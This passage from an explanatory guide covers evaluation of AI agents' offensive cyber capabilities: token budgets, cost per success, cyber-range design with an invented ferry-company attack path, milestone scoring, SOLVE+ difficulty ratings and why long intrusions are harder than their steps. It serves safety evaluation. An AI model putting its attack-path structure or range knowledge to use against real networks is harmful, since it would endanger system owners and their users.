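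Newer models solved harder challenges and solved them more reliably. They also needed fewer tokens for challenges that earlier models could already solve. A more efficient model can still gain more from a large budget, because it can use the extra tokens on challenges that earlier models could not solve.

A larger token budget does not help on every benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. CTF challenges fit this description because an agent can usually recognise a flag when it finds one.

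Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled person needs, using 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The number of tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend. A fixed budget therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first and makes the time horizon look shorter than it is.

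For the strongest models, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens, the budget used for its earlier trend, to about 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's suite in May 2026. Progress also looked faster with the larger budget. According to The Decoder, the estimated doubling time for recent models fell from 67–91 days to 40–50 days.

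### An approximate law and where it fails

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula:

success = a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the gain per doubling, and a moves the whole line up or down. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget grows 25-fold, or log₂(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings, so the gain is 25 / 4.64, or about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

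Extending the line in both directions gives these predictions:

| Token budget | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.4% |
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% |
| 2.4 billion | 60% |
| 820 billion | 105% |

The first and last rows are impossible, so the law can hold only over a middle range of budgets. At small budgets, the actual score stays at zero until the agent has enough tokens to finish the easiest task. At large budgets, the score has to level off before 100%, and it may do so much earlier if some challenges are broken or require a skill the model lacks.

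Within that range, each equal gain in score takes more extra tokens than the one before. Going from 2 million to 4 million tokens per run adds 5.4 points, the same gain as going from 50 million to 100 million.

Forecasts beyond the tested range depend heavily on the shape of the curve. An evaluator could instead assume that each doubling of the token budget adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, as in the time-horizon formula, which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. The resulting S-shaped curve through the same two points predicts 40% at 100 million tokens and 84% at 2.4 billion. Both curves fit the two measurements, so two points aren't enough to choose between their forecasts. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, but for now evaluators have to run the high-budget tests to be confident.

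### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget for one long attempt or split it across several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks that don't test hacking. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, one run of 10 million tokens succeeded 65.7% of the time, while ten runs of 1 million tokens each produced at least one success 72.0% of the time.

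Splitting the token budget across several attempts helped on TerminalBench only when the total was at least 5 to 10 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Splitting also helped newer models less. If a challenge needs 20 million tokens, an agent won't solve it in 1-million-token attempts, however many it makes, so evaluators need some long runs to test whether a model can solve hard challenges.

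### Cost per success

A low success rate may not protect anyone if attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, from December 2025, therefore proposes a measure called expected cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

On one of Irregular's cryptography challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge that included moving between machines, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average cost of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. The successful runs on that challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because an agent stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing one often continues to the cap. Someone who counted only successful runs would underestimate the cost per success by a factor of 135.

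These figures can be very uncertain when successes are rare. For example, a success rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs. The 95% Wilson interval would then run from 0.7% to 20%, and the cost per success could range from about $200 to $5,400.

The cap affects both parts of the calculation. For example, out of ten attempts at a difficult challenge, four might succeed after spending $2, $3, $4 and $15, while the other six would never succeed.

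| Cap per run | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 | 0 | undefined |
| $2 | $20 | 1 | $20.00 |
| $3 | $29 | 2 | $14.50 |
| $4 | $37 | 3 | $12.33 |
| $8 | $65 | 3 | $21.67 |
| $15 | $114 | 4 | $28.50 |
| $20 | $144 | 4 | $36.00 |

As the token cap rises, cost per success falls at first because more runs finish. It then rises because most of the additional money goes to runs that are stuck. AISI and Irregular saw the same pattern on their difficult challenges. AISI recommends looking for the cap where cost per success is lowest to estimate capability without overspending.

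The lowest point is a good estimate of the cheapest way to attack, but it can miss what the model is able to do. In this example, the lowest point is at $4, where the agent has succeeded three times, and the fourth success comes only at $15. If the only successful run on another challenge also needed $15, a $4 cap would make that challenge look impossible.

Irregular considers the measure most useful for attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. For an attacker targeting one closely watched system, the chance of succeeding before anyone notices matters more. Prices also change, and a skilled attacker may have a cheaper setup than the evaluator.

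### Comparing models at the same cost

Kassianik and colleagues compared models on Cybench by cost, and capped spending at $2.10 per run in most tests. The table shows the total cost of each model's 117 runs divided by the number that succeeded. The researchers report figures about three times as high because they divide the cost of all three rounds of testing by the average number of challenges solved in one round.

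| Model | Cap per run | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $1.55 | $0.14 |

Sol has the lowest cost per success only because it refused most of its runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing. Cost per success should be reported with the success rate and the number of refusals.

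The $0.80 row for DeepSeek v4 Flash comes from replaying the same runs and counting any that spent more than $0.80 as failures. Raising the cap to $2.10 cost another $18.45 and gained 12 successes. Each additional success therefore cost about $1.54, over four times the average cost per success at the lower cap.

In the researchers' June run, the larger budget raised Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points and DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 10.3. It raised GPT-5.5's by only 2.6, because that model had already solved most challenges for less than 80 cents. A single cap of 80 cents would therefore have understated Opus 4.8's ability much more than GPT-5.5's.

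The same spending cap can also allow different models different numbers of tokens. Under the $2.10 cap, DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per run and Opus 4.8 averaged 24. A spending cap shows what an attacker can get for a given price, while a token cap is better for comparing how efficiently models use tokens.

The same researchers found much less benefit from spending more on defensive work. They gave agents questions about past attacks and searchable security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, with far fewer tool calls. The absolute scores are doubtful, because the questions are public and Opus 4.8 earned half the points without the logs. But the small gain from doubling the budget suggests that a cap chosen for hacking challenges may not suit other security tasks.

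### Choosing and reporting a budget

The right budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate the most a model can do, she can start with a few long runs on the hardest challenges and raise the cap until the model stops solving new ones. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way. If the score is still rising at the largest budget she can afford, she should report that score as a lower bound.

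To estimate the risk from a particular kind of attacker, an evaluator can instead set the cap at what that attacker could spend. To compare generations of models, she needs to test them all over the same range of budgets, because a small budget may understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's. A test with a large budget can serve all three purposes if she publishes the full curve of score against budget, since readers can then find the score at the budget they care about.

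Published results often omit the limits set on a run. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported scores on five benchmarks outside hacking, and found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit, and 93% gave no cost cap. Some of these runs may not have had such limits, but a reader can't tell them apart from runs whose limits weren't reported.

A useful report of a budget includes:

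- every cap on turns, tokens, time and money, and whether the token count includes text the model rereads;
- how the scaffold compacts the record, and how many answers the agent may submit;
- the number of runs, with the share of failures that ended at a cap, in repetition or by giving up;
- the success rate at several budgets, and whether it was still rising at the highest;
- the total cost, including failed runs, with the prices and the date.

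Irregular also recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent on each unsolved challenge before stopping, because failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a limit in the agent's ability than failure after $2.

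## How a long intrusion scenario is built and scored

The runs with the largest token budgets are usually attempts at long-horizon scenarios, such as AISI's simulated company networks. Each scenario needs a network, a starting position for the agent, a goal, and at least one route from the starting position to the goal. A small range for an invented ferry company shows how these parts fit together.

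### Designing a range

The company has eleven machines in three segments, which are parts of a network with a firewall between them:

- The public segment contains a booking server and a news site.
- The office segment contains a file server, a mail server, four staff computers and a maintenance computer.
- The operations segment contains a passenger database and a timetable server.

The booking server can connect to the office segment because it sends confirmations through the mail server. Only the maintenance computer can connect to the operations segment. The two most important accounts are a ticket clerk's, which gives access to shared files, and an administrator's, which gives access to the maintenance computer.

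The agent starts on its own computer with the usual security tools. It can reach only the two public machines and has no account at the company. Its goal is to submit a random string that the designers put in a passenger record.

The designers then deliberately give the network an attack path, a route to the goal in which each step depends on earlier ones.

| Step | What the agent has to do | What it needs first |
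|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the weakness in the booking server | Nothing |
| 2 | Get ordinary access to the booking server | 1 |
| 3 | Find the clerk's password there | 2 |
| 4 | Find the file server in the office segment | 2 |
| 5 | Log in to the file server as the clerk | 3 and 4 |
| 6a | Find the administrator's password in an old backup | 5 |
| 6b | Gain administrator rights on the file server and recover the password that way | 5 |
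| 7 | Log in to the maintenance computer | 6a or 6b |
| 8 | Read the passenger record | 7 |

The same path looks like this as a graph:

```
           +--> 3 --+           +--> 6a --+
1 --> 2 ---+        +---> 5 ----+         +--> 7 --> 8
           +--> 4 --+           +--> 6b --+
           needs both           needs one
```

Step 5 depends on both branches before it, because the clerk's password is useless until the agent finds where to use it. Steps 6a and 6b are alternative routes, so an agent that misses the backup can still finish. The other machines don't help the agent reach the goal, but it may spend hours on them before ruling them out.

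### Attack trees in CyScenarioBench

Security specialists often write this kind of plan as an attack tree. The goal is at the top, the conditions for reaching it are underneath, and the conditions for meeting those are further down. Each branching point shows whether the attacker needs to meet all of the conditions below it or only one.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark built around such trees. For every step, each tree records what must already be true, which other steps the step depends on, and what limits apply. Step 5 of the ferry scenario would have the clerk's password as a precondition and steps 3 and 4 as dependencies. A limit might be that the clerk's account locks after five wrong passwords.

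An evaluator can use this information to judge an agent's decisions as well as its results. For example, an agent might try to log in to the maintenance computer before it has the administrator's password, which the login requires. Irregular records such impossible moves, along with wrong choices between branches and plans that lead to a dead end.

To make a scenario, the company analyses a real incident to work out what the attackers decided and what constrained them. It turns the analysis into an attack tree and builds a new environment to match. Some environments include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password.

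Irregular tests models at three levels. In the ferry scenario, a task might be to find the clerk's password in a folder of settings files. A path would be one branch of the tree, such as steps 1, 2 and 3. A campaign would be the whole attack, including its alternatives and distractions. If an agent can do a task in isolation but fails at it during a campaign, the problem is probably in how it combines the steps.

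Irregular acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long run are still coarse. An attack tree contains only the routes its designers thought of, and an agent may find another. Outsiders can't check whether the trees are complete because the scenarios are private.

### Building the network

AISI ran its ranges on virtual machines on its own powerful servers, according to Ghanem. This gave it detailed control over the network and a fairly safe way to run software with known weaknesses. It had also considered containers with added firewalls, but these made it hard to include Windows machines and realistic monitoring.

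The designers also have to spread information across the network believably. For example, a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the company works. Ghanem says that automatically generated ranges tend to lose this coherence, because the program combines weaknesses from a list without a story that connects them. But automation makes it much easier to build many ranges, and *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a collection of 1,148 validated ones.

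AISI looked for existing ranges before building its own, but many were designed to train people. These often demonstrate one weakness and leave the learner few ways to go wrong, whereas an attacker in a company network has to explore without knowing what will be useful. Ghanem suspects that better ranges are rare because the people who could build them are busy protecting real networks. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), reports that networks of several machines are expensive to build and maintain. It describes the existing ones as too small and too static to support general conclusions about large companies.

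### Checking the path and resetting the range

A range has many more parts that can break than a short challenge. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* describes the institute's free software for building both. The software uses one file for the evaluation and another for the machines and network it needs. Designers can then make variants of the same evaluation, for instance with a different prompt.

One variant can contain the reference solution. According to Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, the software runs this solution and scores it as it would an agent's run. Any score below the maximum suggests a problem with the setup.

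The ferry range needs a solution for each alternative step, because a single solution that used step 6a would not show whether 6b was broken. The designers should also confirm that the connections they meant to block fail, such as a direct connection from the agent's computer to the passenger database.

Resetting a range between runs means restoring every machine. If the evaluator resets the booking server but forgets the file server, the next agent may find a copy of the administrator's password that the previous agent saved there. Evaluators usually recreate every machine from a clean copy and put a new random string in the passenger record.

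| | Short challenge | Long scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A few files or one server | Several machines in separate segments |
| Route | Usually one weakness | Many dependent steps, sometimes with alternatives |
| Distractions | Few | Machines and information that lead nowhere |
| Proof of success | A flag | A flag, a file left on a machine, or a change to a system |
| Token budget in AISI's April 2026 tests | 2.5 million to 50 million | 100 million |
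| Reset | One small target | Every machine, account and connection |
| Best use | Measuring one skill many times | Measuring whether an agent can combine skills |

### Steps, milestones and the goal

Evaluators mostly score long scenarios by counting the steps an agent completed, recording the furthest milestone it reached, or recording only whether it reached the goal. A milestone marks the end of an important part of the attack. The ferry range could have four: access to the booking server, the file server, the maintenance computer and the passenger record.

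Each checkpoint needs a definition of what counts as reaching it. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate intrusions, gives every checkpoint a pass or fail criterion and a source of evidence. For a checkpoint on a file server, the criterion could be a successful login by a clerk's account, and the evidence could be the server's log. The scorer then doesn't have to trust the agent's report of what it did.

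The table shows how four runs on the ferry range would score. Steps 6a and 6b count as one step, so the maximum is eight.

| Run | Steps completed | Furthest milestone | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follows the planned path to the end | 8 of 8 | Passenger record | Yes |
| B logs in to the file server, then gets stuck | 5 of 8 | File server | No |
| C finds the clerk's password and the file server but never logs in | 4 of 8 | Booking server | No |
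| D finds a direct connection to the database that the designers forgot to block | 1 of 8 | Passenger record | Yes |

Run D reached the goal but has the lowest step count, because its unplanned route bypassed every step except step 8. A model that always did this would average 13% of the steps, while one that always got stuck where run B did would average 63%, although only the first would get the passenger record.

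Giving run D credit for all eight steps because it reached the end would also be misleading, since the score would imply that the agent had found two passwords and moved through the office segment. It is better to count only the steps the agent carried out, report separately whether it reached the goal, and describe its route. The designers can close the unplanned route before further tests, but results from before and after the repair will not be comparable.

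Unplanned routes are a problem. In AISI's Zero Energy range, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines, Help Net Security reports.

Step counts are still useful when agents stay on the planned path, especially if none of them reaches the goal. Xu and colleagues list a similar measure called progress rate, the share of predefined milestones that an agent completes in a long attack. But averages can hide large differences between runs. On The Last Ones, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The goal score shows a clearer difference, because Opus 4.6 never finished.

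Milestones help explain why an agent failed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office technology, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had completed the seven-step scenario in three of ten attempts.

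### AgentCyberRange

AISI's and Irregular's ranges are private. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University built AgentCyberRange, which they describe as the first open collection of ranges for measuring autonomous attacks. Six security experts, each with more than five years of experience, helped build it. It tests two stages of an attack separately.

In the web stage, an agent gets the address of a web application and has to find and demonstrate as many vulnerabilities as it can. The 15 applications contain 110 scored vulnerabilities of 17 types. Of these, 56 were publicly known and 18 were zero-days, meaning nobody had disclosed them when the researchers found them. The researchers added the other 36, placing them where an agent has to explore the application to find them.

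The second stage, called post-exploitation, tests how far an agent can spread through an internal network. The eight ranges contain 156 machines, of which 43 are on planned attack paths and 113 are decoys or supporting services. Each range has three to seven network segments. The prompt gives the agent only the addresses of the entry points, so it has to break in by itself, although the stage's name suggests that it already has access to a machine.

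The researchers provide three levels of information:

| Level | Web stage | Internal stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the application | Addresses of the entry points |
| 1 | Also the location of each vulnerability | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each vulnerability | Also specific weaknesses or clues such as where to find passwords |

Verification is independent of the agent's claims. In the web stage, the agent submits a program that demonstrates each vulnerability, and the verifier checks for a visible effect. For a flaw that exposes a database, the program must retrieve a random string that the researchers stored there. The verifier then compares the attacked address with a reference list, so that an agent doesn't get credit for one vulnerability by exploiting a similar one elsewhere in the application.

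In the internal stage, the agent must leave a marker file on every machine it takes over, and the verifier regularly checks for these files. When a task requires administrator rights, the file must be in a folder that only an administrator can write to. Because the verifier checks the result rather than the method, an agent that reaches a machine by an unplanned route can still score. The researchers warn that their verifiers may miss some partial progress and some valid alternative routes.

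Agents had 150 actions per web application and 500 per internal range, with a two-hour limit for both. Each system made three attempts. The table shows the results at level 0, without hints. "Average" is the mean success rate across the three attempts, and "at least once" is the share of targets that a system solved in at least one attempt. Liu and colleagues call both figures Pass@3, but only the second is pass@k in the usual sense.

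| Model and scaffold | Web, average | Web, at least once | Internal, average | Internal, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
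| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 solved five more targets than Opus 4.7 in the web stage, out of 330 tries, which is too small a lead to mean much. In the internal stage, GPT-5.5's average is about twice Opus 4.7's, but the researchers left out 12 of Opus 4.7's runs because the model refused to continue. There were only 24 runs at each hint level, so the refusals may have removed up to half of Opus 4.7's runs without hints.

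The internal percentages measure the share of machines taken over, not the share of ranges completed. They are consistent with 41 scored targets, two fewer than the machines on the planned paths. GPT-5.5's 31.7% is therefore about 13 machines per attempt across all eight ranges. Agents were told in the prompt that ordinary access to many machines usually scored better than full control of one, which may have made them less likely to pursue a single path to its end.

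The time limit probably lowered some scores. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per internal range and Kimi-2.6 averaged 104, both close to the 120-minute limit, while GPT-5.5 averaged 85.

Hints had different effects in the two stages. The next table shows average success rates at levels 0, 1 and 2.

| Model | Web: 0 / 1 / 2 | Internal: 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% / 32.1% / 33.0% | 31.7% / 32.5% / 46.3% |
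| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% / 20.6% / 23.9% | 15.0% / 10.6% / 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% / 21.5% / 20.0% | 13.0% / 13.0% / 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% / 14.5% / 20.6% | 12.2% / 10.6% / 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% / 14.8% / 14.8% | 11.4% / 10.6% / 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% / 12.1% / 10.0% | 5.7% / 6.5% / 13.0% |

In the web stage, every model scored higher when told where the vulnerabilities were, and GPT-5.5's score doubled. This suggests that the agents often failed to find the vulnerable part of an application. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the first page, but only 11% of those six away.

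In the internal stage, a map alone made almost no difference, but scores rose when the agents also learned about specific weaknesses. Agents spent many actions on machines with nothing to exploit and often failed to search a captured machine for information. In one case, agents broke into a company wiki but missed the passwords that would have led them to the next system. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, failed in the same place.

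The results also varied from run to run. GPT-5.5 found 31 web vulnerabilities over its three attempts, but only 17 of them more than once. Agents sometimes found real vulnerabilities outside the reference list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. These didn't count towards the score, so an agent with a low percentage may still have found other vulnerabilities.

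AgentCyberRange is easier to inspect and rerun than the private ranges, but it leaves out attacks on Windows domains, cloud accounts and people. Its internal ranges consist of containers, which AISI avoided to keep its own ranges realistic. Some ranges include antivirus software or a simulated defender. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, so the results are also weak evidence about the newest models.

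### Rating difficulty with SOLVE+

Irregular asks a scenario's authors to rate its difficulty before any model attempts it, because timing experts is rarely practical when a scenario takes them days.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes the company's original system, which covers finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends it to whole operations. Version 0.5 rates six capabilities:

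- vulnerability research, which means finding flaws in code;
- exploit development;
- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance;
- operational security, which mostly means avoiding detection;
- social engineering, or deceiving people;
- planning and orchestration, which means holding the whole operation together.

The scenario is divided into steps, and each step is rated on the first five capabilities. Planning is rated once for the whole scenario. Each rating is a weighted average of narrower ratings, for which Irregular provides written guidelines. One reconnaissance rating, for instance, is 0 if the prompt names the exact target and 10 if the target actively hides itself and reveals almost nothing at first.

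If a step has n capability ratings, c₁ to cₙ, its score is:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + ... + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

In the published example, exploit development has a rating of 3.0 and operational security has 1.9. The other three ratings are 0, and e⁰ is 1. The calculation is:

ln(20.09 + 6.69 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 4) = ln(25.77) = 3.25

This matches Irregular's figure of 3.2, since the unrounded result is slightly below 3.25. Two ratings of 3.0 give 3.67, which rounds to the published 3.7.

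A rearrangement makes the formula easier to understand:

step score = ln(1 + (e^c₁ − 1) + (e^c₂ − 1) + ... + (e^cₙ − 1))

Each capability adds e^c − 1 to a total, and the logarithm converts the total back to the original scale. The formula subtracts n − 1 so that a rating of 0 adds nothing. A rating of 3.0 adds 19.1, while 1.9 adds 5.7, so the most difficult capability has by far the largest effect.

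The scenario score combines the step scores, s₁ to sₘ, in the same way and adds a fifth of the orchestration score:

scenario score = orchestration / 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + ... + e^sₘ − (m − 1))

Planning can therefore add at most two points. Irregular calls this its current best estimate. The table applies the rest of the formula to a ten-step scenario.

| Step scores | Scenario score before planning |
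|---|---|
| One step at 3.0, nine at 0 | 3.0 |
| Ten steps at 3.0 | 5.3 |
| One step at 7.0, nine at 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Ten steps at 7.0 | 9.3 |

Irregular treats a score below 4 as easy enough for a newcomer, 4.0 to 6.9 as suitable for an experienced researcher, 7.0 to 8.9 as suitable for an expert, and 9 or more as a test of top skills. A scenario made up of ten newcomer-level steps can score in the range for an experienced researcher.

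Irregular's main example is a ten-step exercise based on APT29, a group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its orchestration score is 4.2 and its total score is 5.4. Planning contributes 0.84 of that total and the steps contribute the other 4.56. Irregular gives scores of 3.0, 3.4 and 0.8 for three of the steps, so the other seven would have to average about 2. That is consistent with its description of the first two as the hardest.

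### How far to trust the ratings

The formula is exact, but its inputs are judgements. Irregular calls the scale subjective and tries to make scoring more consistent by using written guidelines and a review by colleagues. In its description of the original SOLVE, it acknowledges that different experts may rate the same vulnerability differently.

A small disagreement between experts can change a scenario's difficulty range. If one expert rates the hardest step in the third row of the table 7.0 and another rates it 6.0, the scenario scores 7.1 with the first rating, which puts it in the expert range, and 6.4 with the second, which puts it in the range below. The score also depends on how the authors divide the work. If they split a step scored 3.0 into two steps that each score 3.0, the combined score rises to 3.7. To keep it at 3.0, they would have to score each half about 2.4.

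The formula also does not account for the order of the steps or how they depend on one another. Ten unrelated tasks get the same combined score as ten tasks in which each needs the result of the previous one. Only the orchestration score can reflect this difference.

Some evidence suggests that the original SOLVE measures real difficulty. Irregular rated 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian contest, and compared the ratings with the contest's results using R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when a line explains none of the variation. R² was 0.83 for the number of teams that solved a challenge and 0.72 for the first-solve time, with both quantities on a logarithmic scale.

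These relationships are strong, but the sample was small, the company chose the challenges, and a few ratings were clearly too high or too low. The comparison covered short challenges, so it can't show whether the newer ratings for stealth, deception and planning are accurate. A useful next test would have several experts rate the same scenarios independently and publish how much they disagree, as the DeepRed researchers did for their checkpoints.

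Even accurate ratings would describe difficulty for people rather than for models, a limit they share with human completion times. Irregular recommends publishing each step's score next to the total. Two scenarios that both score 5.4 may need very different skills, and the separate scores help an evaluator work out which skills an agent lacked when it stopped.

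## Why a long intrusion is harder than its separate steps

Suppose an agent attempts a scenario with 32 steps in a fixed order, and completes each step with probability p regardless of what happened before. It reaches the goal only if it completes every step, so its chance of success is p^32.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
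| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

An agent that fails one step in twenty would look reliable in a test of single steps, but it would complete the scenario less than a fifth of the time. Cutting its failures to one step in a hundred would raise its completion rate to 72%. A modest improvement in a model can therefore look like a sudden jump in a long scenario's results.

### Testing the simple model on The Last Ones

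AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, so it is a convenient test of this simple model. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to get from reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs. If every step were equally hard, p^32 would be 0.3 and p would be about 0.963. The simple model also predicts how far an average run gets. An agent completes at least k steps with probability p^k, and adding up these probabilities gives:

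average steps completed = p + p^2 + ... + p^32 = p × (1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

With p at 0.963, the average is about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22.

This gap is weak evidence by itself, because even if the simple model were right, the average of ten runs would typically differ from its prediction by three or four steps. But other AI models' results differ from the prediction in the same direction. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives newer results for the same range.

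| AI model | Runs completed | Average steps predicted | Average steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Leading US models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 26 | 28.5 |

The last row assumes that 28.5 is the average for the two models with the highest completion rates. Claude Opus 4.6 also fits the pattern. It averaged 16 steps. If p were constant and produced this average, the model would finish 22% of the time, or about twice in ten runs, but it never finished.

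In each case, the agents got further than would be expected from their completion rates. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, while the simple model predicts 12. The most likely explanation is that the early steps are fairly easy for the agents and some later ones are much harder.

### Retries, unequal steps and bottlenecks

The p in the formula is the chance that an agent gets past a step, possibly after several attempts. If each attempt works 70% of the time, independently of the others, the agent gets past the step within r attempts with probability 1 − 0.3^r.

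| Attempts allowed per step | Chance of getting past one step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 2 | 91% | 5% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 93% |

An agent can therefore make many mistakes and still finish, as long as it notices them and tries again. But in practice, retries help less than the table suggests. An agent that doesn't know the right technique will probably fail the fifth time for the same reason as the first. Some mistakes are also hard to undo, such as locking an account by entering wrong passwords, and every retry uses tokens that later steps may need.

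The steps of an attack are rarely equally hard. In Irregular's difficulty ratings for the APT29 exercise published by the research organisation MITRE, using stolen credentials to reach a second machine scores 3.4, while collecting information in the next step scores 0.8. Because the scale is roughly exponential, the credential step adds more than 20 times as much as the collection step to the total inside the logarithm.

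Averaging success rates over unequal steps overstates an agent's chance of finishing. If an agent completes 31 steps 99% of the time each and one step 50% of the time, its average is 97.5%. Its chance of finishing would be 44% if every step had that average rate, but it is actually 0.99^31 × 0.5, or 37%. Making the 31 easier steps perfect would raise this only to 50%, while raising the hard step's success rate to 90% would raise it to 66%.

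The position of a bottleneck also affects the average number of steps completed. Suppose one step succeeds 30% of the time and all the others always succeed. The agent finishes 30% of its runs wherever the hard step comes, but it averages 9.6 steps if that step is first and 31.3 if it is last. If the hard step is nineteenth, the average is 22.2, almost exactly what AISI observed for Mythos Preview. Several moderately hard steps in the second half would fit just as well, so the completion rate and the average aren't enough to locate the difficulty.

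Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the chance of completing the whole intrusion, even if some steps are harder than others, provided that each probability is the chance of completing that step in runs that have reached it. Testing each step as a separate task measures something different, because the agent starts with a short record, a full budget and a working connection. In a full intrusion, it may reach the same step with a long record, little budget left and an unreliable connection through two other machines.

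### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. The model's newer version finished it in six of ten runs, and in May 2026 AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished it in three of ten. By August, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had completed the range. AISI sets nine milestones along the route, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that newer models reach more of them with the same number of tokens.

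Completing a long range is clearly different from completing a long single task. On AISI's narrow suite, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours. The Last Ones takes experts less than twice as long as the longest of these tasks, yet even the newer version failed four runs in ten. It failed these runs even though agents could use up to 100 million tokens on the range, 40 times the limit on the narrow tasks. AISI expects an even higher limit would have helped.

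The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty. Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, has only seven. If Mythos Preview had completed each of them as reliably as the simple model implies for The Last Ones, it would have finished Cooling Tower 77% of the time, but in April it never did. The newer version finished three of ten runs, which implies an average success rate of 84% per step, compared with 98% on The Last Ones. A step in Cooling Tower may involve more work than a step in The Last Ones.

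An early bottleneck can also hide the skill an evaluator wants to measure. Because Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower's office network in April, the test provided almost no information about its ability to attack industrial equipment. An evaluator could measure that ability separately by starting some runs past the office network, with the necessary access already in place.

Kimi K3's results suggest that the individual steps of The Last Ones, a long cyber-range scenario, are not exceptionally hard. Kimi K3 completed the range once. UK AISI and CAISI also tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The Last Ones therefore probably doesn't require exploit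 development at that level.

### Irregular's short and long tasks

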